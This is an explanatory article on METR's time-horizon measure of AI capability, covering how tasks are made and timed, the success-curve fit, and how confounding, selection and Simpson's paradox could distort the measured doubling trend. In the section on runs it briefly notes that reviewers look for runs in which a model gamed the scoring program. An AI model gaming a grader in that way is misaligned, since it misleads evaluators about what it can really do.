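# How task selection affects measured trends in AI performance by task length

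## How a time horizon is measured

A time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if its predicted chance of success is 50% on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. It plotted the horizons of the best models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits this chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

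Ordinary benchmarks can't put GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, and a coding agent from 2025 on the same scale. An ordinary benchmark is a set of tasks of roughly similar difficulty, and a model's score is the share it solves. Early models score near zero and a few years later every new model scores near the top, so for most of its life the benchmark separates only models of about the same age. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in AXRP's *47* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that the aim of the time horizon was to find a vertical axis that would serve for many years of progress. Human time can do that because tasks as different as picking a file from a list and training a neural network can both be measured by how long they take a person.

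### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses about 170 tasks from three sources. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take humans between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each with a fixed time limit of eight hours. One of these is to repair a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, have been scrambled.

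The third source, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), consists of 66 single-step questions that take between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote it last, to extend the trend to older models. Its first analysis covered only models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench, and the trend over so short a span was very uncertain. Adding older models to that analysis would not have helped, because GPT-3 solves none of the longer tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could answer some of the SWAA questions, which extended the trend back to 2019. To avoid biasing the result, the question writers did not run any models on the questions while writing them.

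Kwa and colleagues give these examples along the scale:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a trading simulator to run on a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up |

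All of the tasks come with written instructions and a program that scores the result, and none involves working with other people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the organisation publishes its measurements, defines a single task as a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system for many hours counts as one long task, because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

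METR later replaced the original task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks in 79 families, which group closely related tasks such as "make a 3×3 crossword" and "make a 5×5 crossword". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR revised its task set again for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.

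### Human time

METR measures how long a task takes by paying people to do it and timing them. These people, called baseliners, are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who average about five years of experience. For HCAST, they work in the same computing environment as the models, METR records their screens, and they earn bonuses for success and speed. The 2025 study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For the SWAA questions, METR timed its own staff on a purpose-built web page that stopped timing as soon as they answered, because the usual set-up adds several seconds of overhead, which is longer than a two-second task itself.

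A typical task in Time Horizon 1.1 has about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' completion times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because some people take several times longer than others, and one slow person can raise an ordinary average a lot. Thomas Kwa estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that switching to ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

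Discarding failed attempts is more contestable. On HCAST and RE-Bench together, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR argues that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models: they had never used a required tool, got bored, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on to an easier task. But some surely failed because the task was hard, and excluding their attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and add that the bias is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeed.

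When a task has too few usable human successes, or none, an expert's estimate of its length replaces a measured time. This applied to 21 tasks in the 2025 study and 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. In the variations tested in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), errors in such estimates changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but they changed individual horizons considerably more.

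### From runs to a horizon

To measure a model such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR first connects it to a scaffold, the software through which the model runs commands and reads their output. METR adjusts this set-up on a small separate group of tasks before starting the real attempts. The 2025 study used about eight attempts per task. METR now makes six, or around a thousand runs per model. Reviewers check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring program and runs cut short because the text budget was too small.

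METR then counts each run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks with numerical scores, METR sets a threshold at roughly human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the score that baseliners had to reach, and on RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

What remains is a long list of pairs, a human time and a yes or no. To these METR fits a success curve, the model's probability of success p as a function of human time t:

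log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, using the natural logarithm. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. On the right, a is the log-odds at a human time of one unit (such as one minute), and b is the slope, or how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the a and b that best match the successes and failures. METR fits a and b separately for each model.

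The horizon follows by reading the curve backwards. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so log₂(t) = a/b, and

50% horizon = 2^(a/b).

At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Hence

80% horizon = 2^((a − 1.386)/b) = (50% horizon) / 2^(1.386/b).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. The ratio of 137 minutes to 25 minutes is about 5.5, or 2.45 doublings. The log-odds of success fall by 1.386 over those doublings, so b is about 0.565 per doubling, or 1.88 per tenfold increase in human time. Since log₂(137) is 7.10, a is 0.565 × 7.10, or about 4.01. The fitted chance of success is then 98% on a one-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task.

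The 80% horizon is also hardly an independent measurement. The distance between the two horizons depends only on b, and every task in the suite, short or long, helps determine b. If a new model does better on very long tasks and no better elsewhere, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall. Kwa made this point himself, and would prefer a more flexible curve if there were enough tasks to fit one.

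The fit also weights tasks by the size of their family. Models tend to succeed or fail on all the tasks in a family. A model that can make one crossword, for example, can probably make the others, so a family of sixteen tasks provides much less information than sixteen unrelated ones. METR gives each task from a family of size n a weight of 1/√n, so the family of sixteen counts as four tasks. With equal weights it would count as sixteen, and with weights of 1/n as one. The weighting matters most for the shortest tasks. The 66 SWAA questions belong to only five families, so together they count as no more than about 18 stand-alone tasks.

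METR estimates the uncertainty in a model's horizon by resampling the task families, tasks and runs at random thousands of times and recalculating the horizon each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model from Anthropic, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizon estimates also depend on details of the fitting. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that limits extreme parameter values. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The GPT-5 figures above predate the correction.

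### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling has the same height. It then fits a straight line to the models that were at the frontier when they came out. If the line rises by d doublings per day, the doubling time is 1/d days. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

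Comparing two models gives a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings, in a little over six years, which is about one doubling every 190 days. The fitted line gives a slightly longer doubling time because o3 lies above it. Models since 2024 have improved faster than the long-run line, and in September 2025 Rein tentatively thought that a doubling every four months had become the better description.

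METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so it did not build exponential growth into the fit. METR is more confident in the slope of the trend line than in any single point on it. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy two-hour tasks will overstate the horizon of every model that gets that far. Because the models share these errors, the errors partly cancel when models are compared.

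However, the errors cancel only if the suite's tasks are equally easy or hard for their length across the whole range. If the two-minute tasks are easy for their length and the ten-hour tasks are hard for theirs, difficulty rises too quickly with length in the suite, and the trend line has the wrong slope.

### Two misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. A model could have a long horizon without ever running for more than twenty minutes, or it may run all night and still have a short horizon.

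A model can't be relied on to do all work shorter than its time horizon. On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, it fails half the time. In the 2025 study the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, which the suite is far too small to measure. The work would also have to resemble METR's tasks, which are mostly about software and can be understood without knowing the surrounding project. When METR gave baseliners real problems from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' success rates fitted the baseliners' times much better than the maintainers'. So a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a capable newcomer two hours, which an experienced employee may finish in ten minutes.

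### What else changes with length

Even on METR's own tasks, a 50% success rate averages over tasks that a model reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. Among tasks with human times between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models, with 83% of the sets of repeated runs being all successes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if a model's chance of success depended only on a task's human time and each run were independent. Much of the outcome therefore depends on features of the task other than its length.

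Differences between tasks other than length would do little harm to the trend if they were spread evenly across task lengths. An experimenter could ensure this by assigning lengths to tasks at random, as a medical trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, but no benchmark does this. The length of each METR task depends on what the task involves, so many of its other properties vary with length.

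The kind of task in the suite changes with length. Tasks under a minute are multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions that a model answers from a simple prompt, while longer ones require it to act in a computing environment. Kwa and colleagues observed a jump in success rates at that boundary. They also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as mistakes that cannot be undone or the lack of any way to check an answer. Messier tasks tended to be longer, and very few were both short and messy. The longest tasks are scarce, and Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that their human times are more often guesses. Task writers also influence the mix because, by Kwa's account, they mostly aim for tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two.

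Rein's example of a hard task is to find two inputs with the same fingerprint under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Rein recalled that METR estimated the human time for this task without timing anyone. The task is long, but Rein described it as heavier on expertise than on the number of steps. When a model fails at it, the failure is plotted at many hours of human time, and the fitted success curve treats it as evidence about length. It is therefore unclear how much of the measured fall in success, and of the trend METR reads from it, comes from length itself and how much from other things that change as tasks get longer.

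## Confounding and Simpson's paradox, with a worked example

Statisticians call a property a confounder if it varies with task length and also affects success, so that its effect looks like an effect of length when short tasks are compared with long ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an everyday example. People who sleep in their clothes wake up with headaches more often, but only because drinking the night before leads to both. Among people who drank equally heavily, headaches are just as common in those who undressed as in those who didn't.

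In a task suite, the subject of the tasks could be a confounder, like the alcohol. If most short tasks are file look-ups and most long ones are machine learning research, a model that is bad at research will fail more of the long tasks, even if it would fail ten-minute research tasks just as often. Reading a success curve as the effect of length assumes that there is no such confounding. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's data to study the hazard, the rate at which a model fails at a given point in a task if it has not failed before. It states that its results hold only if difficulty has the same distribution at every task length. This is a strong assumption, because much else changes with length in METR's suite.

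Some uses of a time horizon don't need the assumption. Kwa and colleagues note that a horizon is always relative to a distribution of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark with no causal meaning. A confounder doesn't undermine the claim that a model solves about half of the two-hour tasks in a particular suite. It becomes a problem when someone uses the curve to predict success on longer tasks of the same kind or on a different mix of work, or takes a rising horizon to mean that models are getting better at handling length itself.

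### Confounded slopes, reversals and selection

Confounding usually just gives the success curve the wrong slope, so that success falls faster or more slowly with task length than it would among tasks of a single kind.

In extreme cases, a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled, which is called Simpson's paradox. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, retell the classic medical example, a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded more often than a keyhole procedure on small stones (93% against 87%) and on large ones (73% against 69%), but less often over all patients (78% against 83%). The overall result reversed because surgeons had used open surgery mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat, and the keyhole procedure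 mostly on small ones.

Selection into the sample can distort the trend even without a confounder. This happens when a task's chance of getting into the suite depends on both its length and whether models can solve it. Suppose a model solves 100 of 200 short candidate tasks and 100 of 200 long ones. Evaluators then remove 50 of the long tasks it failed, perhaps because no baseliner could finish them either. The model's success rate is now 67% on long tasks (100 of 150) and still 50% on short ones, so success seems to rise with length. If the evaluators had instead removed 50 of the short tasks it failed, perhaps as trick questions, success would have seemed to fall with length.

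*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes confounding, where bias comes from ignoring a confounder, from selection bias, which comes from analyzing only the cases that were included. Comparing tasks within a domain accounts for differences between domains, but it can't recover the tasks that evaluators left out. METR limits one form of selection bias by keeping many tasks that no baseliner completed.

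### A slope with no effect of length behind it

In this invented example, a suite has 15-minute and four-hour tasks in each of two domains, A and B. An earlier model solves 90% of the tasks in A and 30% of those in B, at both lengths. A later model still solves 90% of those in A but solves 60% of those in B, again at both lengths.

| | 15-minute tasks | 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks from A | 80% | 20% |
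| Success in A, both models | 90% | 90% |
| Success in B, earlier model | 30% | 30% |
| Pooled success, earlier model | 78% | 42% |
| Success in B, later model | 60% | 60% |
| Pooled success, later model | 84% | 66% |

For the earlier model, pooled success is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% on short tasks and 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% on long tasks. The whole 36-point drop comes from the change in the mix of domains. A's share of tasks falls by 60 points, and its success rate is 60 points higher than the other domain's, so pooled success falls by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36 points.

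A logistic curve fitted to the pooled results ignores domain. The log-odds of success fall from 1.266 (78%) at 15 minutes to −0.323 (42%) at four hours, a drop of 1.589. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, so the slope is 0.397 per doubling. The log-odds reach zero after 1.266/0.397, or 3.19, doublings, which puts the 50% horizon at 137 minutes, or about 2.3 hours. Yet the model does no worse on four-hour tasks than on 15-minute ones in any domain. GPT-5's slope on METR's tasks was 0.565 per doubling, so a large enough change in the mix of domains as tasks get longer could by itself produce a slope of realistic size.

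For the later model, the same calculation gives a slope of 0.249 per doubling and a 50% horizon of about 25 hours, an extrapolation far beyond the longest task in the suite. The 50% horizon has grown roughly elevenfold, or by 3.5 doublings, which would count as two years of progress at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days. The model did improve a good deal, but just as much on the 15-minute tasks in B as on the four-hour ones. The 80% horizon rises only from 12 minutes to 32.

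Confounding can also make growth look slower. In the example above, the horizon jumped because the improvement came in the domain that supplies most of the long tasks. Suppose instead that a new model gains the same amount in log-odds at every length. The number of doublings this adds to the horizon is the gain divided by the slope. A gain of 0.8 adds two doublings if the slope is 0.4 and four if it is 0.2. So if confounding has made the slope too steep, the measured horizon grows more slowly than it would on a suite with the same mix of subjects at every length.

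### A reversal

With different invented numbers, the pooled slope reverses. Success in A now falls from 90% on short tasks to 80% on long ones, and success in B falls from 40% to 30%, so longer tasks are harder in both domains. But A makes up 20% of the short tasks and 80% of the long ones. Pooled success is therefore 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% on short tasks and 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% on long ones. The shift towards the easier domain adds 30 points, which outweighs the 10-point drop within each domain.

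The horizon formula still gives 15 minutes here, but this value isn't meaningful as a horizon because the fitted curve slopes upwards. The curve predicts that the model will succeed more than half the time on every task *longer* than 15 minutes.

Such a reversal happens only if the mix of domains changes with length, the domains differ in success, and the shift is large enough to outweigh the effect within domains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which reversals occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. On METR's tasks, pooled success falls with length. For that to be a Simpson reversal, models would have to do better on longer tasks within every kind of work, which is hard to believe. Confounding is more likely to make the measured slope too steep or too shallow.

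### Cases from machine-learning evaluation

Researchers have run into all these problems when evaluating AI systems, though strict reversals are rare and some authors use the term "Simpson's paradox" loosely. The best-documented cases concern the length of a model's own work, not the time a human would take to do the task.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four models answer each question 20 times and measured the length of the reasoning before each answer. The questions came from three mathematics competitions and a science test. On the competition problems, one model, Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B, was right 63.4% of the time on its shortest attempt at each question and 28.9% of the time on its longest. This comparison holds the question fixed. Between questions, length mostly reflects difficulty.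 The same model used an average of 5,700 tokens (pieces of words) on the easiest third of the problems and 16,600 on the hardest third.

Here the two effects act in the same direction, so pooling exaggerates the relation without reversing it. Within each third of the problems, this model's wrong answers were between 4,400 and 5,800 tokens longer than its right ones. Pooling the thirds, using the success rates that the published averages imply, increases the gap to about 9,000 tokens. The gap grows because most of the right answers come from easy problems, which need little reasoning, and most of the wrong ones come from hard problems, which need a lot. The slope of a success curve is inflated in the same way if longer tasks are harder in themselves and also come from subjects that are harder for models.

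Later work mostly confirms this result for answers to the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, among such answers, shorter reasoning generally went with higher accuracy, especially on harder mathematics. But in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length mattered mainly on questions that a model only sometimes gets right. Accuracy on those questions peaked at or slightly below the average length of the model's correct answers and fell for shorter and longer answers. On the hardest third of the science questions in the study by Hassid and colleagues, correct answers were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the four models.

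For coding agents, the relationship between run length and success can reverse depending on whether the analyst holds the agent or the bug fixed. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, which suggested that a long run is a sign of trouble. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) checked this with 19 agents that had all attempted the same 500 bugs from open-source Python projects. When it compared each agent's runs across bugs, every agent's failed runs were again longer, by 14% to 112%. But when it compared different agents on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

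Harder bugs take every agent more steps, which explains at least part of the first result. The second result is also confounded, because it compares different agents. The stronger agents tended to read more code before making an edit, so a longer run may just indicate a better agent. Holding both the bug and the agent fixed would require repeated attempts by the same agent at the same bug, but this dataset has only one attempt per agent-bug pair. The pattern is also not a strict Simpson reversal, since successful runs were longer on only 63% of the contested bugs.

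Tests of recommendation systems are subject to selection because researchers often use ratings that users gave while an older system was choosing what to show them. The films that the older system promoted therefore dominate the data. Jadidinejad and colleagues evaluated 104 recommenders on such data. In one comparison on film ratings, the algorithm BPR beat WMF by 0.373 to 0.369 on a standard measure of ranking quality. But WMF did better on 99% of the ratings, by 0.350 to 0.339. BPR led overall because of the remaining 1%, which covered four films and where it scored 0.695 to WMF's 0.418. The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, but in the strict sense it isn't, because WMF did not win in both groups.

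The study is useful because its answer could be checked using a set of Yahoo music ratings, in which some users had also rated songs picked at random. BPR scored higher than a third algorithm, MF, on the ordinary ratings (0.270 to 0.266) but lower on the random ones (0.169 to 0.172). Leaving out the five most-rated songs put MF ahead on the ordinary ratings too. METR's suite doesn't allow this check because nobody drew its tasks at random from the work people do.

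Pooling can also hide a trend across models. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied why scores on some tests stay flat as models grow and then rise sharply. They sorted the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into ten groups by difficulty and plotted the results of 56 models. Among the smaller models, performance on the easy questions rose with size and then dipped, while performance on the hard questions did the reverse. On one hard question, about where heat *doesn't* flow from, small models tended to answer as if the "n't" were missing. The opposite movements roughly cancelled out in the pooled score, which rose sharply only once performance was improving on both easy and hard questions.

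Because the groups move in opposite directions, this is cancellation and not a Simpson reversal. It still matters for forecasting, because Wu and Lo predicted later performance better by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from before the jump, than by fitting a single curve to the pooled accuracy. The result is weaker because they located the jump by eye, with the later models in view, and because they sorted the questions using the scores of the same small models whose trends they plotted. That sorting may account for some of the contrast between the groups.

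### When to adjust

The usual way to remove confounding is to compare short and long tasks within each domain, then average the domains with the same weights at every length. With equal weights, the earlier model in the first invented example scores 60% at both lengths and the later model scores 75% at both, so the spurious effect of length disappears. In the kidney stone example, weighting both treatments by the overall mix of stone sizes gives success rates of 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole procedure, the reverse of the pooled figures.

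Adjustment is right when the third property affects both length and success, as domain plausibly does. Someone who decides to write a machine learning research task will probably write a long one, and models may be worse at research for reasons unrelated to how long it takes.

If a ten-hour task is harder than a one-hour task *because* it offers more chances to go wrong, then length lowers success by raising difficulty. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* calls a property like difficulty a mediator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a drug that prevents heart disease only by raising the level of some chemical in the blood. The drug will look useless in a comparison of patients who have the same level of the chemical, even though it works. In the same way, comparing only tasks of equal difficulty would remove part of the effect of length, and perhaps all of it. This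 error doesn't always shrink the estimate, as *Not always towards the null* points out, but the estimate no longer measures the whole effect.

With AI tasks, adjusting for difficulty is also nearly circular. Nguyen and Fithian estimate a task's difficulty from which models solve it, combined with the difficulty expected from its human time. Among tasks that models solve equally often, human time can hardly predict success, regardless of how length actually affects it. An analyst who adjusted for this estimate would therefore find almost no effect of length in any suite.

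Data alone can't show whether a property is a confounder or a mediator, since both can produce the same correlations. Epidemiologists face this problem when they study exercise, because obesity may keep people from exercising, or lack of exercise may make them obese. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends reporting the result both with and without adjustment in such cases. This would be sensible for task difficulty too.

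It is better to split difficulty into parts whose causal roles are clearer. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) proposes controlling for any variable that causes the exposure (here, task length), the outcome, or both. The main exception is an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the exposure. The need for rare expertise qualifies for control because, in Rein's MD5 task, it probably both slows people down and makes models fail. The number of steps does not qualify, because having more steps is much of what it means for a task to be longer.

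Comparing slopes before and after a correct adjustment can be misleading, because METR measures slopes in log-odds. Suppose success falls from 90% to 50% in one domain and from 50% to 10% in another as tasks lengthen from 15 minutes to four hours, and each domain supplies half the tasks at both lengths. The mix never changes, so domain isn't a confounder. In each domain the odds of success fall ninefold, a slope of 0.55 per doubling, but pooled success falls from 70% to 30%, a slope of 0.42. Log-odds behave like this whenever the groups differ in success, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, while differences in percentage points don't. In this example, success falls by 40 points both in each domain and overall. A success curve that steepens after adjustment for domain therefore doesn't by itself show that domain was confounding it.

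Task length is measured by how long people take, and slowing down a human baseliner would not make a model fail. The effect of length that matters for forecasts is how a model's success changes when the same kind of task contains more work. Comparing different tasks can reveal this effect only if the analyst has identified and measured every important confounder. An experimenter can avoid this requirement by lengthening a single task and keeping everything else about it the same.

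## The case that the trend survives errors in task length

METR argues that human time puts tasks roughly in order of difficulty for models, over such a wide range that errors in individual times barely change the horizon's measured growth rate. It doesn't claim that human time isolates the effect of length. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the two most important results were the long-run growth rate, with the horizon doubling every six to seven months, and the date when that trend reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours). The exact horizon of any one model mattered much less to Kwa, who admitted having no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

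Benchmark designers have often ranked problems by how few people can solve them. METR instead times people who already have the relevant expertise, hoping that this brings the measure closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein explained on AXRP that models could already answer Mathematical Olympiad questions that almost no one can solve, yet often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. The host, Daniel Filan, worried that METR's approach gives easy and hard tasks similar lengths. Someone who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand needs a couple of minutes, and someone who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long. Rein agreed that difficulty for people is worth measuring too, but thought it misses much of what people can do and models can't.

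The resulting trend in the data of Kwa and colleagues is very regular. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the frontier models' horizons.

### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and plotted it against the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. A straight line through the points had an R² of about 0.83, so length accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. Average success was about seven percentage points lower with each doubling of human time.

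*How to game the METR plot*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that this fit depends on the short SWAA questions. It argues that the line looks good only for tasks under a minute, and that the longer tasks alone would give a nearly vertical line and a very low R². A reader then reran the analysis without the SWAA questions. R² fell to 0.51, but the slope barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.6 points per doubling. Rank correlation, which doesn't assume a straight line, gave a similar result, at −0.90 for the whole suite and −0.71 without SWAA.

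A member of METR's team replied that R² always falls when the range of lengths shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, models would still do better on some than on others, but length could explain none of the difference, so R² would be zero. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that average success falls by 7.5 points per doubling of task length, and that other differences between tasks add variation with a standard deviation of 17 points. If the lengths have a standard deviation of five doublings, length contributes a variance of (7.5 × 5)², or 1,406, against 289 from everything else, and R² is 0.83. If the lengths have a standard deviation of only 2.3 doublings, and success still falls by 7.5 points per doubling, length contributes 298 and R² is 0.51.

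So the nearly equal slopes are good evidence that the relation holds on longer tasks, and the lower R² doesn't show otherwise. But human time is still a weaker predictor on tasks over a minute, which matter most now that current models pass almost all the shorter ones. Among these longer tasks, length doesn't explain about half the variation in average success. The figure of 0.83 also depends heavily on the contrast between the SWAA questions and all the other tasks, which differ in format as well as length.

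The growth rate gives a more direct test. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 172 days using only HCAST and RE-Bench and only models from 2023 onwards, compared with 207 days using the whole suite and models from 2019 onwards. The difference is within the margin of error.

The essay also suggests that METR's logistic curve makes exponential growth almost inevitable. It reproduces the trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, without using which tasks the model solved. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that fitting a cruder curve to each model's results also gave exponential growth. Another reader got a similar trend with local regressions, which assume no overall shape. The employee attributed the trend to the tasks being spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take, while models' raw scores on them rise at a fairly steady rate.

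On this account, the recorded human times convert AI scores into time horizons, so the question is how errors in those times would distort the result.

### Why levels and growth rates differ

Let t be a task's true human time, and suppose that METR records c·t^a. (This a is unrelated to the a in the formula for the success curve.) The constant c represents an error that is proportionally the same at every length. For example, if baseliners take twice as long as the intended kind of worker on every task, c is 2. The exponent a represents an error that changes proportionally with length. METR overestimates long tasks relative to short ones if a is above 1, and underestimates them if a is below 1.

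Write H for a model's true 50% horizon and b for its slope. The success curve is then

log-odds of success = b · log₂(H / t).

Replacing t with the recorded time r = c·t^a gives

log-odds of success = (b/a) · log₂(c·H^a / r).

This is still a logistic curve, and it crosses 50% where r equals c·H^a. Therefore

log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂ c + a · log₂(true horizon).

On METR's chart, c moves every model up or down by the same distance, which does not change the slope of the trend. The exponent a multiplies the slope, so if true horizons double every D days, recorded horizons double every D/a days.

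Forecasts are more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours is eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon is half as long, reaching 167 hours takes one more doubling, or another 0.6 years. If the true doubling time is twice as long, it takes another 4.8 years. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift the date by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years.

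How far *a* is from 1 depends on the size of the error and the range of task lengths over which it builds up. Suppose METR records the shortest tasks correctly and the longest at twice their true length, with the error growing smoothly in between. Kwa puts the suite's range of lengths at roughly 10,000-fold, which makes *a* 1 + log 2 / log 10,000, or 1.075. Measured growth is then about 8% too fast, and a recorded doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a true one of 223. If the same twofold error builds up entirely between one hour and 30 hours, *a* is 1 + log 2 / log 30, or 1.20, and growth within that range looks 20% too fast.

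| Overestimate of the longest tasks | Built up over a 10,000-fold range | Built up between 1 and 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Growth 8% too fast | Growth 20% too fast |
| 4 times | 15% | 41% |
| 10 times | 25% | 68% |

This arithmetic supports Kwa's claim that even errors correlated with task length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time. It gives less support to the recent trend, because the newest models' horizons depend mostly on the longest tasks.

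### Errors that build up with length

Kwa's January note reports this worry from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham. METR has no successful timed attempts for most of its longer tasks, so it has to estimate their lengths. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

The last column of the table shows how large the errors would have to be. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, puts the doubling time in METR's newer data at about four months, compared with nearly seven for the original long-run trend. If all the recent growth took place between one hour and 30 hours, METR would have to overestimate its 30-hour tasks about tenfold relative to its one-hour tasks for errors in length to explain the whole difference. A twofold overestimate would only make a true doubling time of 4.8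 months look like four. Cunningham's worry therefore casts more doubt on the size of the acceleration than on whether it happened.

Kwa and colleagues found a large error of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. They got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. Annotators had sorted the SWE-bench bugs into broad time ranges by estimating how long an engineer would need after already spending a few hours with the code. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to bugs in the "under 15 minutes" range. When it paid baseliners to fix four of those bugs, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two bugs from the one-to-four-hour range took 132 minutes on average, close to the 120 that METR had assigned.

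The recorded times were therefore far too short for the easy bugs but looked about right for the harder ones. The two groups are 4.9 doublings apart in the recorded times and only two apart in the baseliners' times, so a is roughly 2.5. Dividing the growth rate by 2.5 lengthens the doubling time from 70 days to about 170, much closer to the result on METR's own tasks. Six bugs are too few to trust that figure, but the models' horizons follow the same pattern. Claude 3 Opus, an early-2024 model, had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, whereas o1 had similar horizons on both.

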